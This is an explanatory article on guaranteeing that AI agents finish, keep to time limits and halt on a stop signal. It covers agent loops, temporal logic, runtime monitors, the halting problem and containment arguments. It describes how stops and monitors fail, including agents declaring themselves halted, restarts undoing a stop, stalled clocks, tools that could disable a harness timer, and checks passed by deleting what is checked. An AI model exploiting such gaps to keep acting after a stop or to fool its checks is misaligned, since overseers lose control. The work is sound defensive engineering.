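# Guaranteeing that an AI system finishes, keeps to its time limit and stops when told

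## What it means for an AI system to stop

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, with little or no human approval along the way. Eventually it has to stop, because it has finished the work, it has run out of time or somebody wants it to. Long before such agents existed, computer scientists worked out how to state requirements about stopping and prove that a system meets them, and lawmakers have now begun to ask for such requirements. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them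 down.

A builder who says that an agent "will stop" may be promising any of three things:

- The task ends at some point, with no limit on when. This is termination.
- The task ends within a stated time or number of steps. This is bounded termination.
- The system halts when it receives a stop signal, a command from outside. The longest time it can take to do so is its stop latency.

An agent that always ends within two hours also ends at some point, so bounded termination includes termination. Obeying a stop signal is a separate property. A nightly job that always ends within the hour but ignores every command until then has bounded termination and no working stop signal. Other systems are meant to run until someone stops them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report in Wired, describes a mode being tested for OpenAI's coding agent Codex,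 in which the agent sets itself follow-up tasks and keeps working until a user puts it to sleep. Users of such a system depend entirely on the stop signal to end its work.

### Forty servers

Suppose a company has an agent install a software update on each of its 40 servers. The agent may make at most three attempts per server. It must halt within 7,200 seconds (two hours) of starting and within 60 seconds of a stop signal.

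Three attempts on each of 40 servers make at most 120 attempts. This limits the number of steps but not the time they take, since a single attempt can hang forever on a dead network connection. That is why there is a separate limit in seconds.

Both time limits concern halting, not finishing. The agent has *finished* when it has reached the task's goal, here 40 updated servers. It has *halted* when it takes no further actions, whatever the state of the work. If the two hours run out with 37 servers updated, the agent should halt unfinished. If it updates all 40 and then starts tidying old log files, it has finished but not halted. An engineer can reasonably promise that the agent will halt on time, but nobody can promise that it will finish on time, because three of the servers may have broken disks.

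### An agent is a loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program, which engineers often call a harness, turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly. *How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model's reply contains text, requests to use tools, or both. The harness runs the tools, adds their results to the conversation and calls the model again. Each round trip is a turn, and the loop ends with the first reply that requests no tools. GitHub's *agent loop* describes the same cycle for the company's command-line agent.

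In this design, the loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* warns students that there is no guarantee this will ever happen. Harnesses therefore add limits, though a developer may have to switch them on. Anthropic offers caps on turns and spending, and both default to "No limit". An agent can also take more turns than the cap allows, because if a message the user sent while it was working is still waiting when it reaches the limit, that message starts a new turn and the count restarts.

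Some real agent code contains loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for these loops in an agent's source code. In 6,549 public code repositories, the tool reported 74 suspected cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One confirmed loop repeated for as long as the model's replies asked for a web search, adding each result to the history sent with the next call. It might well end in practice, but only the model's output could end it. Because the tool finds only what is visible in source code, 68 is a minimum for those repositories, and it doesn't measure how often running agents get stuck.

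The three-attempt limit for the 40 servers has to be a counter in the harness that no text from the model can change, because the agent might not follow a limit that is only written into its instructions.

An agent's loop can end before the agent has finished its task, so the harness usually records why the loop ended. In Anthropic's software, the result carries the code "success" if the loop ended normally, and different codes if it reached the turn or spending limit or stopped because of an error or a cancelled request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five exits for a production loop: a verifier confirms the goal, the loop reaches its maximum number of steps, the budget runs out, recent steps have changed nothing, or an unrecoverable error occurs. It counts only the first as successful. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses a looser standard and treats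 a reply with no further actions as the normal successful ending.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) object in *Bounded Loops* that, in the agent frameworks that dominate current use, a step ends when the agent's own output reports that it has finished, and later steps build on that report. They want a separate checker that the agent cannot alter. This is sound advice, but a separate checker can still pass work that isn't finished. In their own catalogue of agent loops, they found 47 checks that an agent could pass by deleting the thing being checked, and all 47 had been through review. The server example has a similar problem, because the check "no server reports the old version" passes if every server is offline. So "finished" will mean here that a separate program has queried all 40 servers for their version number and each has returned the new one.

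### Four things that can stop

Suppose the stop signal arrives while the agent is updating server 18. At least four things are going on, and each can stop while the others continue.

The model may be generating text, which is the easiest part to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This is the kind of stop latency needed for the 60-second limit, but it covers only model output. A command that the model requested a minute earlier may still be running elsewhere.

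The agent's loop, which runs around the model, stops when the harness makes no further calls. "Cancel" means different things in different products, which *Airlock* (2026) tabulates. In Microsoft's AutoGen, cancelling a run kills the programs that execute code, but some tools and the message in progress run to completion. In Semantic Kernel, also from Microsoft, agents that have already received a message continue. Under A2A, a protocol for handing tasks between agents, the receiving side attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed".

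Processes that the agent started can keep running after its loop stops. The installer on server 18, for example, is a separate program that does not need the loop. Some harnesses also stop what the agent started. When an agent hits Anthropic's spending cap, for instance, the software also stops any background agents that agent launched. Many harnesses do not do this. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six agent frameworks and confirmed work that continued after a run was cancelled, which it calls cancellation orphans, and work that continued past a time limit, which it calls timeout zombies. In all five frameworks that can hold an action for human approval, the hold paused one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead.

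Finally, a system's effects in the world can remain after it stops. Server 18 may be half updated and out of service, and it will stay that way after every process has ended. Taking away the agent's permissions does not repair it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a credential can leave behind actions that an outside service has already accepted, as well as triggers that will start new work later. A stop signal prevents further effects, but a halted system by definition takes no action to undo earlier ones.

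A stop requirement has to state which of these it covers, or its time limit means little. For the 40 servers, "halted" will mean that the model produces no output for this task, the loop makes no more calls, and no process the agent started is running or scheduled to run on any machine. The 60-second limit covers the time until all three conditions are true. The condition of the servers needs a separate requirement.

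### What a record of a run can show

Whether an agent kept to its limits depends on its *trace*, the sequence of states and actions in one run, with times where they matter. For example, an agent might start at 0 seconds, update server 1 at 50, receive a stop signal at 900 and halt at 942. A requirement divides all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and computer scientists distinguish two basic types of requirement by how a violation appears in a trace.

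A *safety property* is a requirement whose violation always shows after a finite part of a run. An example is "the lift never moves with its doors open", because any violation happens at a particular moment and nothing that happens later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can refute it. An example is "every letter I post will arrive some day", because a letter that hasn't arrived after ten years may still arrive later.

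Termination is a liveness property. However long an agent has been running, it might still stop later, so no test can show that it never will. A deadline turns this into a safety property, which a test can show to be violated. If the limit is two hours and the agent is still acting after 7,201 seconds, it has violated the requirement, and nothing it does later can change that. Similarly, "halts eventually" after a stop signal is a liveness property, while "halts within 60 seconds" is a safety property. The requirement with a time limit is stronger, and a stopwatch is enough to check it. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events, can express both forms exactly.

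Doing nothing usually satisfies a safety property. An agent that halts in its first second meets both time limits without updating any servers. A useful requirement therefore also covers finishing. For example, it might require the agent to update every server that would accept the update within three attempts, provided there is enough time and no stop signal comes.

### A guarantee in three parts

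Showing that every possible trace is acceptable, not just the tested ones, requires an argument about the system and its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general framework for such arguments. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world; a *safety specification*, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

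In their formal version, a policy π is the rule by which the system picks its actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns them a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. For the server agent, ψ could be the probability that a run meets both time limits, and the permissible set could be all values from 0.9999 up. A proof that every run meets both limits would put ψ at 1. Their use of "safety" is broader than the formal definition above and covers the most important requirements of correct behaviour, so a "safety specification" can include a liveness property such as termination.

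The specification for the 40 servers consists only of the two limits, the attempt count and the definition of "halted". The verifier might combine a proof about the harness with a calculation of the longest time each step can take. Most of the difficulty is in the world model, which has to cover how long an installer can run, whether the network can lose a stop signal, what a server does when somebody kills a process halfway, and whether the clocks are right.

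The world model also has to cover the language model. This may be possible because a world model in this framework need not predict a single outcome or probability distribution. It can allow a range of behaviours, as long as the guarantee holds for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, and the approach suits a language model equally well. The engineer assumes that the language model may request any tool at any turn, and proves that the harness halts regardless. Because "any tool" includes one that could switch off the harness's timer, the timer has to sit where no tool can reach it. The approach doesn't work for a requirement such as "never give harmful advice", which Dalrymple and colleagues offer as an example of a hard specification, because meeting it depends on what the text says.

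A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as its world model, and the paper gives a simple way to quantify this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each of the 120 attempts counts as a step, this lower bound is about 98.8 percent when ε is one in 10,000 and about 88.7 percent when ε is one in 1,000.

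The paper discusses stopping itself only briefly. It lists hardware that is provably time-limited ("mortal") or has a remote-operated kill-switch among the tasks that need no complex specification and could bring value soon. For deployment, it proposes monitoring for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the AI system if they appear. It also suggests deploying a system for a finite period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the system passes verification again. These are design proposals, and the paper contains no proof about a kill-switch. None of its eight worked examples takes stopping as its main requirement.

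The paper warns that disabling the controller of a self-driving car in traffic would not be safe, so it calls for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In its autonomous vehicle example, that backup has a smaller specification of its own. This is in some tension with the claim that a kill-switch needs no complex specification. The claim is plausible for a switch that only has to cut the power, but much less plausible if the stop also has to be harmless. For example, cutting the power to all 40 servers would meet the 60-second limit, but server 18 might never start again.

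## Writing the stopping requirement as a formula

Two engineers could disagree about whether an agent meets the requirement "halt within 60 seconds of a stop signal" if it halts after 40 seconds and starts again after 90. Writing the requirement in temporal logic settles such disagreements, because each formula is either true or false of a given trace. In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about programs.

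### The operators

The formula is built from *propositions*, which are true or false of a single state. The server example needs four. *Finished* and *halted* keep their earlier definitions. *Stop* is true at the moment somebody sends the stop signal, and *released* is true at the moment an authorised person allows a halted agent to resume.

The usual symbols combine propositions: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators that look ahead along the trace:

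- X p, "next p": p holds in the next state.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or in some later state.
- G p, "always p": p holds now and in every later state.
- p W q, "p weak until q": like p U q, except that q may never come, in which case p must hold forever.

Only X and U are basic. F p is short for "true U p", G p for ¬F¬p, and p W q for (p U q) ∨ G p.

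The simplest requirement on the server agent is F finished, which means "eventually, the agent has finished". A run satisfies it whether it finishes after 40 minutes or 40 years.

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a run that ends has only finitely many states. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) make such a run infinite by repeating its final state forever. If an agent halts for good after 942 seconds, every state in its trace from that point on is a halted state.

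### Seconds and probabilities

LTL can express the order of events but not how far apart they are. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds this by attaching a time interval to U. In the version that Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) use in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, a trace is a list of actions with timestamps, and the interval limits how long q may take to arrive. F≤60 p then means that p holds at some point within the next 60 seconds. This is enough for the main requirements on the server agent:

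- F≤7200 halted: "within 7,200 seconds of the start, the agent is halted."
- G(stop → F≤60 halted): "always, if a stop signal comes, the agent is halted within 60 seconds." This is a bounded response requirement.
- G(halted → (halted W released)): "always, if the agent is halted, it stays halted unless and until somebody releases it."

The last formula uses W instead of U because U would require someone to eventually release every halted agent, and the company may never want to release this one.

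Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same time-bounded operators to measured quantities. It suits machines that count as halted once a measured quantity falls below a threshold. For a robot arm, the requirement might be G(stop → F≤2 (speed < 0.01)), with speed in metres per second. STL also gives a margin, which is the amount by which the arm meets or misses the requirement. If the arm's lowest speed in the two seconds after a signal is 0.03, it has missed the requirement by 0.02. STL adds little for the server agent, which is either halted or not.

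Nobody can guarantee that the agent will always finish by a deadline, so this requirement needs a probabilistic formula. P≥0.999[F≤7200 finished] means that the agent finishes within 7,200 seconds with probability at least 0.999. The notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which counts time in steps of a mathematical model, so each step must represent one second. The formula covers all possible runs together, so one late run doesn't refute it. Whether it is true has to be calculated from how often disks fail and how long installers take.

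Some reasonable requirements can't be written in any of these notations. For example, an operations team might want 95 percent of the stops in any month to take under ten seconds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, discusses a similar requirement, a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window. Ordinary temporal logic cannot express counts or averages, so the survey recommends richer languages that can.

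### Why a deadline turns liveness into safety

Alpern and Schneider gave the exact definitions of safety and liveness that researchers still use. A property P is the set of acceptable infinite traces.

- P is a *safety property* if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning such that all infinite continuations of that beginning also violate P.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has at least one infinite continuation that satisfies P.

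F halted fits the second definition, because any finite trace can continue with a halt.

The formula F≤7200 halted fits the first. If a trace violates it, we can cut the trace off just after its first state later than 7,200 seconds. No continuation of this finite beginning can add a halted state within the first 7,200 seconds, so every continuation also violates the formula.

The argument assumes that the trace has a state later than 7,200 seconds, but mathematically it might not. An agent could act at 7,199 seconds, at 7,199.5, at 7,199.75 and so on, halving the gap each time. It would take infinitely many actions before the deadline and never halt, which violates the formula. But any finite part of this trace could continue with a halt at exactly 7,200 seconds, so the violation never shows. No real computer behaves like this, but a carelessly defined model can allow it, and then the proof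 fails. Amara and colleagues require that timestamps never decrease, which still allows them to stall. They therefore add the assumption that time keeps advancing without limit before proving what monitors can detect.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. Alpern and Schneider note that the proof of a safety property shows that some fact holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The proof of a liveness property needs a quantity that cannot fall forever. They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "update all 40 servers without touching any other machine", updating all the servers is the liveness part and not touching other machines is the safety part. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved this theorem in a different way in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and checked every step with the proof assistant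 Isabelle.

### What a monitor can conclude

A formula describes the whole trace, but a monitor has access only to the trace so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts: *true* if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, *false* if none does, and *inconclusive* otherwise. They show how to turn any LTL formula into a monitor that gives a true or false verdict as early as possible, and they extend the method to a logic with clock times.

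In the earlier trace, the agent receives a stop signal at 900 seconds and halts at 942. The verdict on F≤7200 halted is inconclusive until 942 seconds and true from then on. The verdict on G(stop → F≤60 halted) is inconclusive throughout, because somebody might release the agent and send another signal, which it might ignore. If the agent had still been running just after 960 seconds, the second verdict would have been false.

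Without the 60-second limit, the formula becomes G(stop → F halted), and the verdict on every finite trace is inconclusive. After any finite trace, the agent could halt at once and stay halted. Every signal, past or future, would then have a halt after it, so the formula would be true. But somebody could instead send a signal and the agent could run forever, which would make the formula false. Amara and colleagues use the same kind of requirement, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", as their standard example of something no monitor can check.

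| Formula | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| F finished | Yes, once the agent finishes | No |
| F≤7200 halted | Yes, once it halts in time | Yes, after 7,200 seconds |
| G(stop → F≤60 halted) | No, another signal may come | Yes, 60 seconds after an ignored signal |
| G(stop → F halted) | No | No |
| G(halted → (halted W released)) | No, it may restart later | Yes, when it restarts without a release |

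Amara and colleagues also prove a rule that requires only the text of an MTL formula. We write the formula using just U, ∧ and ¬, then count the negations around each U that has no time limit. A monitor can catch every violation if all the counts are odd, and confirm every satisfaction if all are even. For example, G(stop → F≤60 halted) becomes ¬(true U (stop ∧ ¬(true U≤60 halted))). Only the outer U lacks a time limit, and it sits inside one negation, so a monitor can catch every violation. If we delete the 60-second limit, the inner U also counts, and it sits inside two negations. One count is then odd and the other even, so the rule guarantees neither result.

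A vendor's claim that a requirement is "monitorable" needs clarifying, because researchers define the word in more than one way. For Bauer and colleagues, a requirement is monitorable if a monitor might still reach a verdict. "Finish, and never touch a server outside the list" meets this definition, because the agent could always touch a forbidden server and the monitor would detect it. But the monitor would never detect a violation by an agent that stays within the list and runs forever. For Amara and colleagues, a monitor must be able to catch every violation or confirm every satisfaction, and no monitor can do either for this requirement.

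Several monitors that each check part of a requirement can also miss a verdict that a single monitor checking the whole would give. Amjad and colleagues give the example F a ∨ F ¬a, which is true before anything has happened, since a must be either true or false in the first state. At that point, F a and F ¬a are each still inconclusive on their own.

### Formulas that hold when they shouldn't

A well-formed formula can still be true of a run that the formula's author would call a failure. Checking the formula against short traces is a good way to find such errors.

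Suppose the agent starts at 0 seconds, updates the last server at 5,000 and halts at 5,010, and nobody sends a stop signal. The formula G(stop → F≤60 halted) is true of this trace, and it would be true even if the agent had no stop mechanism. Alpern and Schneider point out that any requirement of the form "A leads to B" holds when A never happens. A thousand runs without a violation are therefore no evidence that the agent stops when told, unless somebody sent stop signals during them.

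A less obvious version of this mistake is to define *stop* as "the harness has received the signal". Suppose an operator sends a signal at 900 seconds, the network loses it, and the agent works on until 5,010 seconds. By that definition *stop* was never true, so the formula holds. *Stop* has to be true when somebody sends the signal, so that the formula covers the network as well as the agent.

Next, suppose the stop signal comes at 900 seconds and the agent halts at 942. At 1,000, a supervisor program that restarts crashed services starts the harness again. G(stop → F≤60 halted) and F≤7200 halted both hold because the agent was halted at 942, even if the restarted agent then runs all night. Only G(halted → (halted W released)) is false, and a monitor can report the violation at 1,000 seconds.

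In that formula, *released* must be true only at the moment of release. If it stays true after the first release, W is satisfied at every later moment and the agent may undo any later stop. Even when *released* is defined correctly, the agent can run past the two-hour limit after a release, because the halt at 942 has already satisfied F≤7200 halted. The company can either treat each release as the start of a new run with its own 7,200 seconds or use the stricter formula G≥7200 halted, "at every moment from 7,200 seconds on, the agent is halted".

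Formulas that check only the first event of a kind have a similar problem. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) discusses a published formula, F resp → (¬resp U req), which means that if a response ever occurs, none occurs before the first request. The formula is true of the trace "request, response, response", although the second response has no matching request. If an engineer writes "the agent does not resume until somebody releases it" in the same style, the formula will catch an unauthorised restart only if it is the first restart.

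Clocks can fail as well. Suppose the trace has a stop signal at 900 seconds and then an endless series of installer actions, all timestamped 930. The agent never halts, but the trace never passes 960 seconds, so a monitor never reports a violation. This can happen if the harness measures only its own processing time, which does not advance while the harness waits for something else. The timestamps should therefore come from a clock that the agent and its workload cannot delay.

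Counting steps instead of seconds leads to the same problem. *SoK* gives "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as an example of a requirement that temporal logic can express. A limit in steps is weak for stopping because, if the installer hangs after the stop signal, the agent takes no further steps and never exceeds a limit of five. A monitor that runs only when the agent acts has this weakness even if its formula is in seconds, so it needs its own timer.

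Finally, suppose the stop signal comes at 900 seconds, the agent writes "halted" in its log at 905, and the installer on server 18 runs until 1,400. If *halted* means "the agent has reported that it halted", the formula is true. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj criticised the same error in agent frameworks that let an agent declare its own work done. The remedy is to determine the value of *halted* from outside the agent, by checking the model service, the harness and the process list on every server. The engineer also has to choose a value for when server 18 doesn't answer. Treating silence as "not halted" will cause some false alarms, but it prevents a network failure from being recorded as a successful stop.

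### What researchers specify about AI agents

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements for agents built on large language models. Temporal logic was the formal basis of 13, more than any other approach. Only one relied on probabilities, which is surprising because the behaviour of these agents varies from run to run.

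Stopping is largely missing from this work. Dantas and colleagues compare seven systems by the kinds of requirement they handle: the order of actions, memory and personal data, use of tools, credentials, interaction between agents, and attacks. They do not include termination or stop signals. Their own definitions also assume that the agent finishes. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and interpret formulas with a version of LTL for finite traces. An agent that never stops has no plan in this sense, so a proof about all plans does not cover it.

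Individual systems follow the same pattern. In *Soteria* (2026), a trace is a finite list of tool calls, each with its arguments and result. Its example formula requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. *VIGIL* (2026) covers rules such as performing a check before a sensitive action and meeting an obligation before releasing a document. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) likewise concerns the order in which tools may be called. These are useful safety properties, but a list of calls and results without timestamps cannot express a 60-second limit. It also handles a hung call badly, because a call that never returns has no result to record.

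Engineers increasingly ask a language model to write the formula. The survey reports that models produced LTL with correct syntax more than 90 percent of the time, but in a 2023 test the formula had the intended meaning in only 44.4 percent of cases. That rose to 86.11 percent when a person could clarify the requirement interactively. Current models may well do better. Whoever writes the formula, a correct proof of the wrong one gives false confidence. Checking a new formula against a few short traces, such as a lost signal or an unauthorised restart, takes little effort and can catch errors of meaning before anyone tries to prove it.

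*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment of how agent tasks end. It models a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. A sub-task moves from CREATED through states such as READY, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS, and can end in COMPLETED, ERROR or CANCELED. The paper lists 30 properties, 16 for the host agent and 14 for sub-tasks. Many use computation tree logic, which covers all of a system's possible futures. In this notation, AG means "always, in every possible future", AF means "eventually, in every possible future", and AX means "in every possible next state".

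Seven of the 30 directly concern how a task or a call ends:

- Every sub-task eventually ends (TL1): AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED})).
- A sub-task in ERROR stays there (TL9), and so does one in CANCELED (TL11): AG(state = CANCELED → AX(state = CANCELED)).
- Every user prompt eventually gets a response (HP1), and every sub-task that the host hands out eventually produces a result (HP5).
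- Every call to another agent (HP13) or to a tool server (HP14) eventually gets a response.

The two permanence properties are valuable because they rule out a cancellation being undone. The others all require something to happen "eventually", with no time limit, so no test can refute them. For example, a sub-task that keeps failing and retrying forever violates TL1, but every finite part of its trace looks like a sub-task that may yet succeed. The properties for calls also depend on parties outside the host agent's control. Allegrini and colleagues describe them as an assumption that outside operations end in a result or a failure such as a timeout, but a developer still has to build that timeout.

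No property in the list requires that a user's request to cancel leads to CANCELED, let alone within a given time. The list also makes ERROR and CANCELED permanent but not COMPLETED, so a sub-task could keep returning from COMPLETED to READY and running again forever without violating any of the 14 sub-task properties. A builder who adopts the list should add the missing rules.

Two of the progress properties conflict with stopping. TL2 requires every READY sub-task that needs an outside agent or tool to reach DISPATCHING eventually, and TL4 requires every sub-task in DISPATCHING to reach IN PROGRESS. If a user cancels a sub-task in DISPATCHING, TL11 requires it to stay in CANCELED, so it never reaches IN PROGRESS and TL4 is false. Read literally, the 14 properties together therefore rule out that cancellation. The fix is to accept CANCELED as an outcome, as the paper already does for sub-tasks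 that have switched to a fallback.

The server agent has the same conflict. If it obeys a stop signal at 900 seconds and nobody releases it, it never finishes, so obeying the signal violates F finished. With an exception for stop signals, the requirement to finish becomes F(finished ∨ stop), and the probabilistic version becomes P≥0.999[F≤7200 (finished ∨ stop)].

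## Proving that a program finishes, and what the halting problem rules out

Only a proof can show that a program always halts. Programmers regularly prove this for particular programs, and the proof for the server agent takes only a few lines. People often object that Alan Turing showed such proofs to be impossible, but his result does not rule out proofs for particular programs.

### The halting problem

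The halting problem is to write a program H that takes the text of any program and any input, and correctly reports whether that program halts on that input. H itself must always halt. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) laid the groundwork for the proof that no such program exists.

Suppose H did exist. We could then use it to write a program D, which takes the text of a program P and does the following:

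1. D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" for this case, and it halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The halting problem rules out a single procedure that always gives an answer and is right about every program. A procedure can still be right about some programs, such as all those without loops, or output "unknown" when it can't determine the answer. A tool that always outputs "unknown" is never wrong, so how often a tool does this matters in practice.

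A tool that never makes a false claim about whether programs finish must leave some programs undecided. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give an example in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. In the simplest version of their argument, A is a checker that always halts and never makes a false claim. The program G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "always halts", and otherwise stops. A cannot output "always halts", because G would then loop forever and the claim would be false. So G always halts, and anyone who trusts A can prove this even though A cannot report it.

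Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted AI system cannot reason at a human level. Their definition of "human level" is strict, since a system falls short if it misses even one program that a person can solve. A second checker that assumes A is accurate could also certify G, but it would miss another program. The result doesn't affect an engineer whose program has no copy of the checker inside it.

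### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized the halting result. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given *non-trivial* property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. An example is "never outputs a command to delete a file".

*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) outlines the proof, which turns any procedure for deciding such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, we work with the opposite one), and choose some program Q that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input i, we write a new program that first runs M on i, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q does. If M halts, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. If M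 runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. We could therefore find out whether M halts on i by deciding whether the new program has the property.

Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how long it takes. We can easily decide whether a program halts on a given input within 7,200 steps by running it for that many steps. *Free Agency and Determinism* recounts a similar point by the physicist Seth Lloyd, that if programs that make decisions all have a time limit, another program can predict every decision. But no predictor can always be much faster than the programs it predicts, because a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted before its own time ran out.

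### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses the best human minds. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. They define containment as a control strategy that prevents a machine from acting when doing so would harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. This requires a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R will harm humans when its input is D, the state of the world.

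The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. The function Harm, which decides whether any given program will harm humans, would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

The halting problem shows only that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. To apply this result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objects to this assumption. It argues that designers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and could build an AI system that doesn't run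 arbitrary programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that a machine built to tackle epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. Current coding agents are some evidence for this view, since they can write and run almost any program.

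To meet a requirement about stopping, though, the harness can limit how long each program runs instead of restricting which programs the agent runs. If the harness kills a program after 60 seconds, the program ends whether or not anyone could have predicted what it would do.

Their definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action. The theorem doesn't rule out a strategy that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless. Such a strategy will block some harmless programs, but if its proofs are correct, it will never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the error rate stays above zero even in the best case, but those errors can all be harmless programs that the strategy blocks.

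They also point out that it can be hard to prove whether even a tiny program finishes. When they wrote, about 40 Turing machines (simple theoretical computers) with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. So hard cases can arise without anyone designing them, but people can still solve them one at a time.

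Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 agent loops without an effective limit, which is evidence that some AI engineers should think about whether their programs halt. CSER goes too far when it says that AI engineers almost never need to.

### Does halting make alignment decidable?

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that because Rice's theorem means nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, developers should build systems whose design guarantees the properties they want, starting with halting. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that takes an input and the AI system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

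An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it always halts. But a program that calls the network in a loop, as an agent's harness does, may never halt. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that, after a certain number of steps, forces the system into a final state that no later input can make it leave. They claim that guaranteeing halting this way "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties", including alignment. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), repeats the claim. Both versions state that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

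As a claim about all programs that halt, this is false. Take any program M that needs no input, and write a program B that does the following with a whole number n:

1. B runs M for n steps.
2. If M has halted by then, B outputs "bad".
3. Otherwise, B outputs "fine".

B halts for every n, but it outputs "bad" for some n exactly when M halts. So if we could decide whether an always-halting program ever outputs "bad", we could solve the halting problem.

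Restricting a language to programs that always halt helps a little, because some non-trivial properties become decidable, whereas Rice's theorem leaves none for programs in general. Hoyrup (2015) worked out exactly which properties are decidable in such languages in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*. One kind depends only on the outputs for a fixed, finite set of inputs. For example, we can decide whether a program outputs "fine" for n = 5 by running it. A less obvious kind depends on how far down a list of all the programs in the language we must go to find one that reproduces the given program's first few outputs. Every decidable property is some combination of these two kinds. "Never outputs 'bad'" isn't decidable, because programmers can write B even in such a restricted language.

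The claim becomes true if the counter has the same limit for every input. Suppose a program takes at most N steps and reads at most one bit of input per step, where input includes random choices and messages from other machines. It can then read at most N bits, so it has at most 2ᴺ different runs. We can apply the judge to every run, provided that the judge always halts and uses only what the program read and wrote. This argument does not apply to B, because B takes more steps as n grows. A counter whose limit rises with the input therefore guarantees halting without making alignment decidable.

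Even with a fixed limit, checking every run is usually impractical. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of steps. That is also the number of possible ten-character messages, at eight bits per character. A computer that checked a billion messages a second would need about 38 million years to check them all, and an input such as a server log is much longer than ten characters.

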